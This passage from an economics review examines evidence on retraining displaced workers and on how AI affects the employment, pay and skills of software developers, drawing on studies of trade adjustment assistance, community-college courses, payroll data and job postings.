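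Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result with a stronger design. Government investigators decide whether trade hurt a worker's employer, and some approve more applications than others. Workers from the same industry can therefore have different chances of getting help, for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Hyman used these differences to study about 300,000 displaced workers.

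People who took up the programme gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training but had earned about $50,000 more than similar workers after ten years. A third of this gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. Hyman estimates a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year, counting lost pay as part of the cost. He considers this a lower bound because some approved workers never used the programme.

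The earlier study followed people for only four years. Training could take two or three of those years, and many trainees then entered a labour market in deep recession, while the people in the comparison group had looked for work before the recession. The two groups may also have differed in ways the matching did not account for. These are good reasons to prefer Hyman's estimate, although it includes the effect of the additional unemployment benefit as well as the training.

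The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman attributes this to skills going out of date, partly because the gain faded only in states where training was short. Another possibility is that workers without training slowly caught up, since losses after a layoff usually shrink with time. If outdated skills are the main cause, what these courses taught lost value much faster than the 1% to 4% a year that most studies find for a person's whole education.

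### Community-college courses

Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a year of community-college courses raised displaced workers' later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Workers were not randomly assigned to training, so they compared trainees with other displaced workers, accounting for earlier pay, education, industry and local conditions. On average, trainees completed about 0.6 of a year, and few finished a degree or certificate. For men, finishing a degree added nothing to the gain from the individual courses in it.

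The gain in earnings depended heavily on the subject. A year of courses in more quantitative subjects, including technical training, mathematics and science, raised earnings by 14% for men and 29% for women. Other courses brought little or no gain, yet they made up about half of the credits men completed and nearly two-thirds of those women completed. The Heldrich Center (2020) at Rutgers University cites later work by the same economists, who estimated the gain from a year of high-return courses, such as health subjects and technical trades, at about $4,000.

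Most of the gain may come from working more hours rather than from higher pay for skill. *The Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2001), an earlier version of the research, found that more than half came from extra hours. For prime-age workers, a year of courses raised hourly wages by less than 2%.

A year of college cost about $8,000 to provide, of which the student paid roughly $1,500. Lost earnings were a bigger cost. Full-time students earned 60% less than similar workers if they were under 35 and 75% less if they were older, though some might not have found work anyway. Assuming half of this gap was a real cost of studying, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that younger men got back $3.88 for each dollar they put in and older men $2.27. Including the public subsidy and the cost of raising taxes lowers these returns to $2.04 and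 $1.34. For older men, less quantitative courses cost society more than they returned.

In one example, a course costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year to earnings. At 2% interest, it leaves a 30-year-old with 35 working years left about $40,000 better off, and a 50-year-old with 15 years left about $15,700 better off. But this assumes the new skill keeps its value. If the skill lost 15% of its value each year, the gain would fall to about $1,700 for the 30-year-old and $1,000 for the 50-year-old, and the course would not be worth taking at either age if it cost $12,000.

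### Retraining from AI-exposed occupations

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for AI. It covers 1.9 million periods of training funded under the Workforce Investment Act and its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, between 2012 and 2024. Before 2020, trainees from highly AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,000 a quarter more than similar job seekers who did not train. By 2022–2024, the gain was about $3,000 a quarter. (Another version of the abstract gives $900 and $2,900.) Trainees from less exposed occupations had high gains throughout.

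The August 2025 version explains that Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation group and had a similar level of AI exposure. They were also as close as possible in age, education, location and other characteristics. Occupation codes were missing for most trainees, so the comparison used 108,215 periods of training. It covered earnings for three quarters before the programme and three quarters after.

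Before training, trainees and the job seekers they were paired with earned almost the same, although the study had not matched them on pay. This makes the comparison more credible, but the groups still differed. Among people from exposed occupations, 30% of trainees already had a job when they joined, compared with 20% of the job seekers. Caseworkers also decided who could train, and they may have chosen people they expected to do well.

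The gains look too large for such modest courses. Jacobs and Canedy cite figures that imply an average training voucher of about $2,500. Even if lost pay raised the total cost of a course to $20,000, an ordinary 7% return would add only $1,400 a year to earnings, far less than the recent estimate of $12,000. Some of the estimated gain probably comes from selection or from the unusually strong demand for workers after the pandemic. The Workforce Investment Act experiment can't settle this, because it could have missed a gain of $1,000 a quarter.

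The August version emphasised a different result, that people aiming for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less from training. That figure compares a gain of $1,039 a quarter for everyone aiming at highly exposed occupations with $1,466 for everyone coming from them, which is awkward because many people belong to both groups. Trainees aiming at less exposed occupations gained $2,272, so compared with them the shortfall was 54%.

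The revised abstract no longer gives the 29% figure. Hyman and colleagues now attribute the recent gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. In the August version, they linked the gains mainly to a tight labour market. Both explanations could be right, since workers can change occupation more easily when employers are short of staff.

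### The AI Retrainability Index

Hyman and colleagues also rank occupations by how well people leaving them move into more AI-exposed work. In simplified form, their AI Retrainability Index is:

index = average over new occupations of (change in AI exposure × pay gain rescaled from 0 to 1)

Both parts are relative to the matched job seekers. In the August version, the only broad groups with positive scores were legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts and media. The Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* presents a positive score as meaning that an occupation is highly retrainable, which would be good news for programmers.

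The formula doesn't quite support this. Rescaling turns the worst pay change into 0 and the best into 1, so a fall in pay can still count as a positive number. The sign of the score depends on whether people moved into work more exposed to AI. Paralegals, the largest occupation in the top-ranked group, often became insurance claims clerks, a job that AI may also take over. Many nursing assistants raised their pay, probably by qualifying as registered nurses, but the occupation ranked low because their exposure to AI hardly changed.

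In 25% to 40% of occupations, the average trainee moved into work at least as exposed to AI and did at least as well on pay, compared with matched job seekers. The share was 21% to 23% among occupations that were already highly exposed.

### Training with employers

Jacobs and Canedy are less optimistic about the same federal programme. In 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, 27% of participants with enough data returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Pay often rose, but the routine content of people's work hardly changed. The study has no comparison group, so some of the rise in pay may be recovery from a period of unusually low pay. Only about 5% of these participants received any training, which may explain why they changed occupation less often than the trainees in the other study.

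Employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, had the best results. This makes sense because employers who help run a course know which skills they need and may hire the people who finish. But employers choose their apprentices, and the people they choose might have done well without the training. Such training is also rare. In 2023–24, less than 10% of the programme's training was paid on-the-job training, and apprenticeships made up 2%.

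### How much of the loss comes back

Five years after losing their jobs, workers with long service typically earn about 16% less than similar workers, though Jacobson and colleagues found losses of about 25% in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. The table applies Jacobson and colleagues' community-college estimates to both losses. A worker who has lost 16% earns 84% of the old pay, so a 9% rise restores 7.6 percentage points, or 47% of the loss.

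| Courses completed | Rise in earnings, men / women | Share of a 16% loss recovered | Share of a 25% loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 of a year, usual mix | 5% / 8% | 28% / 41% | 16% / 23% |
| One year, usual mix | 9% / 13% | 47% / 68% | 27% / 39% |
| One year, more quantitative | 14% / 29% | 74% / all | 42% / 87% |

These shares leave out pay lost during the course. They also apply to people who chose to train, and Jacobson and colleagues warn that people persuaded to enrol by larger subsidies would probably gain less.

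The share of lost earnings that Trade Adjustment Assistance recovers depends on a worker's earlier pay. Someone who had earned $50,000 a year and then earned 16% less would lose $80,000 over ten years, so a $50,000 gain from the program would recover about 60% of the loss. Most of that recovery would come early, because the yearly gain disappears by year ten.

Small retraining programmes can't be expected to recover large pay losses. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a worker whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000 a year. At a 7% return, restoring the missing $5,000 a year would take an investment of about $70,000. That might cover 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in earnings lost during the training.

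### Would this work for software engineers?

The exposed workers in the Hyman study were most often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. They had earned about $44,000 a year in 2010 dollars, and 35% had a college degree. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the results should not be generalised beyond this population.

These trainees gained mainly by moving into work less exposed to AI, and they gave up little pay to do so. Before training, people from less exposed occupations earned only about 12% less than people from highly exposed ones. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver may not take a pay cut. A software engineer who moved into truck driving or nursing would usually give up much more pay, and the better-paid alternatives, such as data analysis or finance, are also highly exposed.

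Time out of work also costs an engineer more. As an invented example, suppose an engineer who earned $150,000 is laid off and can find another job at $126,000, 16% less. A year of full-time study would then cost $126,000 in lost pay, before fees. With 20 working years left and a discount rate of 5%, the course would have to raise pay by about $10,000 a year to break even. If the new skill lost 15% of its value each year, the raise would have to start at nearly $26,000, more than the $24,000 lost in the layoff. This example shows why a long course in a fast-changing skill is a poor investment for someone who can already find a fairly good job.

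Engineers have some advantages. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 356 occupations on worker characteristics that help people change jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores. The scores don't measure how much pay these workers would recover. Engineers can also learn while employed, which avoids most of the lost income, but studies of publicly funded training provide little evidence about people who do that.

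## Which skills lose value when a machine does part of the job

Whether an engineer needs retraining depends on which part of the job a machine takes over. Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine does one of them, skill at that task loses value, but skill at the remaining tasks can become more valuable. In past cases, pay tended to rise when machines took over an occupation's easier tasks and to fall when they took over its hardest ones. Experienced workers were sometimes worse off even when their occupation was growing.

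### When faster coding means more work

Suppose a new software feature takes 10 hours: 6 writing code and 4 deciding what to build, designing it and checking the result. If an AI tool halves the coding time, the feature takes 7 hours (these figures are invented).

The tool affects demand for developers in three ways. It replaces 3 hours of human coding on each feature. A developer who used to finish four features in a 40-hour week now finishes almost six, and spends 57% of the week on design and checking instead of 40%. And because features cost less to make, customers may order more of them.

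If orders stay the same, developers have 30% less work. Total work grows only if orders rise by more than 10/7 − 1, or about 43%. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which orders rise for each 1% fall in price. If the price falls by the same 30% as the labour, the elasticity has to be above 1. At exactly 1, customers spend as much in total as before, which pays for the same number of hours at the same wage. (Orders then rise by 43% rather than 30% because the effects of many small price cuts compound.)

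| Price elasticity | Orders | Hours of coding | Hours of design and checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −50% | No change | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −40% | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | −29% | +43% | No change |
| 2 | +104% | +2% | +104% | +43% |

Even when total work stays the same, demand shifts from coding skill to design skill. Coding hours recover fully only if orders double.

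The elasticity usually has to be well above 1, because developers' pay is only part of the price. If pay makes up 60% of the price, the price falls by 18% and the elasticity has to be about 1.8. The elasticity has to be higher still if the AI tool is expensive or the company keeps some of the savings as profit. In their study of patents and earnings, Kogan and colleagues estimate that the corresponding elasticity between American industries is about 1.9. That would be just enough in this example, but an average across industries is weak evidence about software.

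New tasks can also create work. If checking the AI's code adds 1.5 hours to each feature, orders need to grow by only 18% to keep total hours of work the same. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the creation of work through new tasks the reinstatement effect and the loss of work to machines the displacement effect. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

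This arithmetic gives the hours of design work customers will pay for, but not the hourly rate. If orders rise by 43% and few people can design software well, the rate should go up. If many can, they will move into the job and the rate may even fall.

### Easier tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) centre their theory in *Expertise* on this supply of qualified people. They start with two American occupations whose routine work computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

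Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping and left clerks with harder problems, so fewer people were qualified for the job. Inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations and left workers with mostly counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

One model ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest and assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. Workers must do every task in their job that a machine can't, so only people who can do the hardest of those tasks can enter the job. When a machine takes over an easier task, workers spend more time on the hard ones and produce more, but nobody new becomes qualified. When it takes over the hardest task, less skilled people can enter and pay falls.

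In the model, machines learn the easiest of the skilled tasks first and work upwards. An occupation's pay rises at each step until machines can do its hardest task, then drops at once to the level of jobs that need no special skill. Rising pay therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill will keep its value. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of chess, where teams of humans and computers could briefly beat either alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play.

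To test the theory, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that would work for any occupation. They used the words in official job descriptions. A word counts as expert if people rarely come across it and it mostly belongs to one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually signals economics, whereas "pernicious" is rare but turns up in many fields. The score for each word is roughly:

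expertise = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for how widely the word is spread across subjects. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color" scores 39 because "color" is about a thousand times as common. Each task's score is the average of its words' scores, and the occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

Occupations with higher scores pay more, even after accounting for workers' education. But the measure underrates technical tasks described in ordinary words such as "analyze" and "test", which is a particular problem for science and engineering. It also fails for managers, whose job descriptions are vague.

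Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. By 2018, for example, dispatchers no longer rerouted telegraph circuits, which was an expert task, and proofreaders no longer placed a proof and the original side by side, which was an easy one.

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
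| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3% | +14% |

These changes are relative to other occupations. More tasks increase demand for workers, so pay and employment both rise, whereas greater expertise reduces the number of people who qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. The pattern fits the theory, but changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation, so they are a poor basis for predicting what will happen to any single occupation.

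A stricter test used only routine tasks, which made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay rose in occupations predicted to require more expertise and fell in those predicted to require less, as the theory implies.

The evidence on employment was much weaker. The estimated effect was close to zero, but excluding four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, made it ten times as large. Employment in these four had collapsed because of automation and trade. One reason to treat them as exceptions is that, in the model, machines always leave some work for people. But these occupations matter most to anyone worried that AI will eventually do nearly all of a job.

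The model also assumes the elasticity of demand is above 1. Autor and Thompson accept that there may be fewer accounting clerks simply because companies needed only so much bookkeeping. Software developers could face the same problem if customers don't want much more software.

### Why experienced workers can lose from a useful technology

Autor and Thompson could not determine how much of the change in an occupation's pay came from changes in pay for people already in it and how much came from different people joining. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who has spent ten years building a skill. Kogan and colleagues followed individual workers by linking survey data to tax records.

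They selected breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones, and compared their text with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They used GPT-4, an AI model, to identify routine tasks, which people can do by following explicit rules. They counted a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning that it should make workers more productive, if it resembled the other tasks. Amazon's patent for one-click buying was closest to the routine work of order clerks. For computer programmers, a patent on installing licensed software was closer to their routine tasks, and one on training neural networks to their other tasks.

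Workers highly exposed to labour-saving technology (at the 90th percentile) later earned about 3% less than those with typical exposure. The losses affected blue-collar and white-collar workers, young and old, and people at every level of pay within their occupation. The same difference in exposure to labour-augmenting technology lowered earnings by about 1.7%. Industry-wide innovation raised earnings by about 2.5%, which partly offset these losses and helped workers whose own tasks had not changed.

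Kogan and colleagues found that technology meant to help workers reduced the earnings of existing workers, mainly white-collar, older and higher-paid ones, while new entrants' earnings rose. Employment in the affected occupations grew by about twice as much as it fell after labour-saving technology. Average hourly pay in the occupation rose only slightly, so it doesn't reflect most of the change in individuals' earnings.

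In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) argue that some skills belong to a particular generation, or vintage, of technology. They give the example of glass blowers in the early 1900s. A new machine for making sheet glass still needed skilled operators, but operating it took a different skill from blowing glass by hand. By 1905, many hand workshops had closed and the blowers' wages had fallen by 40%.

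In simplified form, their later model gives the effect of a labour-augmenting technology on an existing worker as:

change in pay = exposure × (rise in the price of skill − average skill lost − additional loss for the most skilled)

The technology makes usable skill more valuable but leaves existing workers with less of it. In the model, some workers lose the skill they have built up and start again at a level unrelated to their old one. Top performers who start again usually fall a long way, while below-average workers may improve. New entrants are paid the higher rate for their skill and have no old skill to lose.

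The earlier study did not separate the two kinds of technology, but it gives an idea of how much more the best-paid workers lose. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered earnings over the next five years by about 2% on average, and by more than 4% for workers paid the most relative to others in the same occupation and industry.

The evidence is less clear on how these losses happen. The earlier study found that job loss explained only a modest part of top earners' losses, which suggests their pay fell behind while still employed. In the later results, a higher risk of job loss explains about three-quarters of what top earners lose from labour-augmenting technology. The later figure fits better with the evidence that outdated skills cost workers most when they have to find another job.

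### Is writing code the expert part?

Autor and Thompson argue in a 2026 essay that AI should raise pay for senior developers, because routine coding and debugging are easier tasks for them and they add more value through design and difficult problems. They expect junior developers' pay to fall, since writing working code is the expert part of that job. The number of junior developers might also grow, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills.

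The prediction for juniors does not fit easily with the model behind it. A nurse might know what a hospital's scheduling software should do and be able to judge whether it works, but be unable to write it. In the model, anyone who can do the harder task can also do the easier one, so such a person can't exist. If there are many people like this, coding kept them out of the profession, and AI could lower pay for senior developers too. Senior developers are better protected if designing reliable software takes years of experience that few people outside the profession have.

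The table compares these predictions with those that follow from Kogan and colleagues' results.

| If AI mainly… | Pay | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| does the easier part of the job | Rises for those who can do the rest | Falls relative to other occupations |
| does the expert part of the job | Falls | Rises, as more people qualify |
| replaces routine programming work | Falls for all exposed developers | Falls |
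| makes developers more productive at non-routine work | Rises for new entrants, falls for older and highly paid developers | Rises |

The two accounts differ most on senior developers. Autor and Thompson expect them to gain, while Kogan and colleagues' results suggest that many could lose. The outcome probably depends on what a senior developer is paid for. Design judgement should remain valuable whoever writes the code. Knowing the quirks of one framework, or how to organise a team that writes everything by hand, is more likely to lose value, as the glass blower's skill did.

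Kogan and colleagues also used their model to project how AI would change workers' earnings over five years. For computer and mathematical occupations, they estimate a loss of 2.0% from automation, a gain of 5.8% from higher productivity and a loss of 7.3% from outdated skills. The net loss is 3.5%, slightly less than the 4.0% average for all workers and much less than the 8.7% for office staff. Without the loss from outdated skills, which applies only to existing workers, earnings would rise by 3.8%, which is roughly what the model implies for a newcomer who learns to work with AI from the start.

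The 7.3% is about 1.5% a year, within the 1% to 4% that most studies find for a whole education. But the projection relies on GPT-4's classification of which tasks AI could do or assist with, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4. AI may now be able to do some of the assisted tasks alone, which would increase the loss from automation and reduce the gain from productivity. The projection also leaves out the benefits of growth across an industry, and including them would raise the estimate.

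Liu et al. (2025) expect AI to shift demand towards occupations with less education and lower pay, because it mainly replaces cognitive work. This would reverse the pattern of the past two centuries, and it is a reason not to assume that AI will help software developers just because earlier technology tended to favour educated workers.

Average pay for senior developers could rise because their judgement has become more valuable, or because companies have dismissed those whose skills were out of date. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same developers for several years, including those who leave the profession.

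## Employment and pay of software workers since 2022

Software work in the United States has become harder to enter since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the pay of people already doing it has held up. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and a pandemic hiring boom ended, and economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

### The gap for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They included only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared workers of the same age.

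Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of general job loss.

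The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs more often. The share of young workers leaving an employer each year fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. However, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

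The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish automation, in which people hand over a whole task, from requests for help with work they continue to do themselves. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment grew by 8 to 10 percentage points less among 22–25-year-olds, with almost no difference among workers over 40. Where requests for help were more common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

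To test whether codified and tacit knowledge explain the age difference, the researchers had another AI model score 7,514 job titles on how much each job relies on them. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations with high codified scores, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with high tacit scores. After adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, the codified result is no longer statistically significant, but the tacit result remains significant.

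This fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge and makes experience more useful. It is weaker evidence about software in particular, because the scoring instructions given to the model described programming as codified, and judgement and complex problem-solving as tacit. The scores are therefore not independent evidence that coding is the codified part of a developer's job.

### Figures for software developers

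The 19% gap is often quoted in discussions of software, but the most exposed group also includes customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists. Leaving out all computer occupations reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only slightly, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points.

The August 2026 study charts developers' employment by age without printing the values. Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* quotes the researchers' 2025 finding that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. An October 2026 headline in Tech Times UK, *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, also gives a 20% fall for young developers. This may well be the same figure, by then more than a year old. The researchers have since changed how they match job titles to occupations, so the current number could be somewhat different.

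It is unclear how total developer employment has changed. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but a government household survey shows coding jobs growing quickly for most of that period. The two sources cover different people and define the occupation differently, and ADP's clients may not be typical of the companies that employ developers.

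### Coding jobs and the industries around them

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used the Current Population Survey, a household survey, to count people in occupations where programming is an important skill, according to a government database of job requirements. These "coders" made up about 3.7% of American employment. Most were software developers, programmers, web developers and computer scientists, but the group also included some physicists and the people who program computer-controlled machine tools.

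The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. This could have come from a wider slowdown in the industries that employ coders, rather than from AI. For example, a software company whose sales stall may hire fewer accountants and salespeople as well as fewer developers.

To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with the other jobs around them. In simplified form:

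expected growth = Σ (share of coders in industry i × growth of other jobs in industry i)

Suppose half of all coders work in software firms, where other jobs grow by 4%, and half work in banks, where other jobs grow by 2%. Coding jobs should then grow by 3%. If they don't grow at all, the 3-point shortfall is specific to coders. The method assumes that when an industry grows or shrinks for ordinary reasons, its mix of occupations stays the same.

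With this control, coding jobs still grew about 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it. Slower growth in the surrounding industries therefore explains less than a fifth of the original slowdown, but roughly two-fifths in the industries that employ the most coders. Crane and Soto estimate that there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs three years after the release if growth had not slowed. They do not count these as jobs lost to the economy, because many of the people who would have held them probably found other work, and some may now write code under a different job title.

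As a check, they applied the same method to the occupations least exposed to AI and found no slowdown in the full sample. They also tried it on historical cases, where it correctly shows a large loss specific to telephone operators. It shows one for bank tellers too, even though the number of tellers stayed roughly flat, because the rest of banking grew while cash machines took over much of the tellers' work. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to open, which helped banking grow. The method can't account for that kind of benefit, so it would miss a similar one if AI helped the software industry expand.

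The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also uncertain. On their chart, coding jobs fall clearly behind only from mid-2024, when AI tools had become much better at programming, but a formal test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They suspect that the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from what came later.

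### Vacancies have recovered more than hiring

Vacancies look better for experienced developers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, counted almost 15% more American software postings in mid-2026 than in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise between May 2025 and May 2026, so postings for less senior roles rose too. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them also senior, accounted for 37% of the rise.

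The recovery began after software postings had fallen by more than half during 2022 and 2023, and in mid-2026 they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Indeed measures the recovery from the launch of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software, and suggests the timing may not be a coincidence. That may be right, but postings that have fallen so far can recover for many reasons. Occupations with high AI exposure generally had the largest falls in postings after May 2022 and the largest rebounds after May 2025, so software was not unusual in either period.

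By autumn 2026 the recovery seemed to be weakening. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the past year. There were fewer openings in November than in March.

US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired at the 2022 peak. Between January 2024 and the latest data, worldwide openings rose by 44% while US hires fell by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to recruit. Alternatively, companies may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton (2025) suggesting that AI encourages this. The comparison is also imprecise because the openings and hires cover different regions.

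The number of hires is probably the better guide for a beginner. It also fits the payroll data, in which employers were hiring fewer people and losing fewer of their existing workers.

### Pay has held up

Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026, looks at computer systems design, the industry of companies that build and run software for others. This industry employs more coders than any other. Its employment had fallen by 5% since autumn 2022, yet its average weekly wages had risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. (Neither figure allows for inflation.)

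If companies stop hiring beginners, average pay goes up even when nobody gets a raise. This could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. If a company with 20 juniors earning $80,000 and 80 seniors earning $150,000 cut 5% of its staff, all of them juniors, its average pay would rise by about 2%. Wages in computer systems design rose by about 8.6% relative to the national average. Even if the company instead went from 20 juniors to 5 and from 80 seniors to 90, its average pay would rise by only 7.6%.

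Davis also compared 205 occupations by their experience premium, meaning how much more experienced workers earn than beginners. The median premium was 40%, and it ranged from under 10% for fast-food cooks to more than 100% for lawyers. AI exposure on its own had no relationship with wage growth after 2022, but the picture changed when Davis took the premium into account:

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in yearly wage growth with one standard deviation more AI exposure |
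|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points |
| Among the highest tenth | About +0.2 points |

The first two rows imply that exposure stops being a disadvantage once the premium reaches about 49%. Davis concludes that the returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. The analysis uses average wage growth in each occupation, so it does not show whether experienced workers' pay rose faster than beginners' within an occupation. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data on individual workers, the returns to experience rose early in careers but not late in them.

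Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary trends by age or AI exposure in the ADP records. Young developers were a slight exception: their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. Autor and Thompson had expected junior developers' pay to fall. Companies may have cut back mainly on lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those still hired.

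Crane and Soto also found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and they give the same warning about averages.

### How much of this did AI cause?

The table shows how the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for other differences between occupations. The gap is growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

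| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15 | −19 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −6 |
| All three | −8 | −5 |

Rising interest rates do not appear to explain much of the gap, although the evidence doesn't fully settle the question for software. They are a plausible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are in fields such as construction, which have little AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so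 it may understate how sensitive technology companies that depended on cheap borrowing were.

Pandemic over-hiring better explains part of the slowdown. Employment in the software industry grew by almost 9% a year before the pandemic, faster still during it, and hardly at all after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto found that by 2025 total employment in coding-intensive industries was about where its earlier growth would have predicted. Over-hiring can therefore explain why these industries stopped growing, but it does not easily explain why coding jobs fell behind other jobs in the same industries, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular.

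A related objection is that exposed occupations were already declining before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell back close to its starting level by November 2022. A correction alone should have ended there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points. Frank and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and AI chatbots cannot have caused that earlier decline.

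Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for degrees halves the gap in one set of firms and cuts it by about two-thirds in the other, where the remainder could be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may hurt graduates more because it is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect of AI. But if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is the right one. They present the adjusted and unadjusted figures as a range. They also found a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so a poor market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

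Researchers disagree about how much remote work contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it explains much of the fall, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. In their data, from online professional profiles and job postings, the link with AI exposure largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll data and found the reverse. AI exposure remained important, while the link with remote work faded. Since the methods are so similar, the disagreement probably comes from the data or from how each team identifies junior employees.

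From 2022, American tax law also required companies to spread the deduction for research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years. Evidence on whether this reduced hiring is thin and mixed. The slowdown in coding jobs also appears in industries that do less software research, and the gap for young workers remains when the study leaves out technology companies, so the tax change is unlikely to be the main cause.

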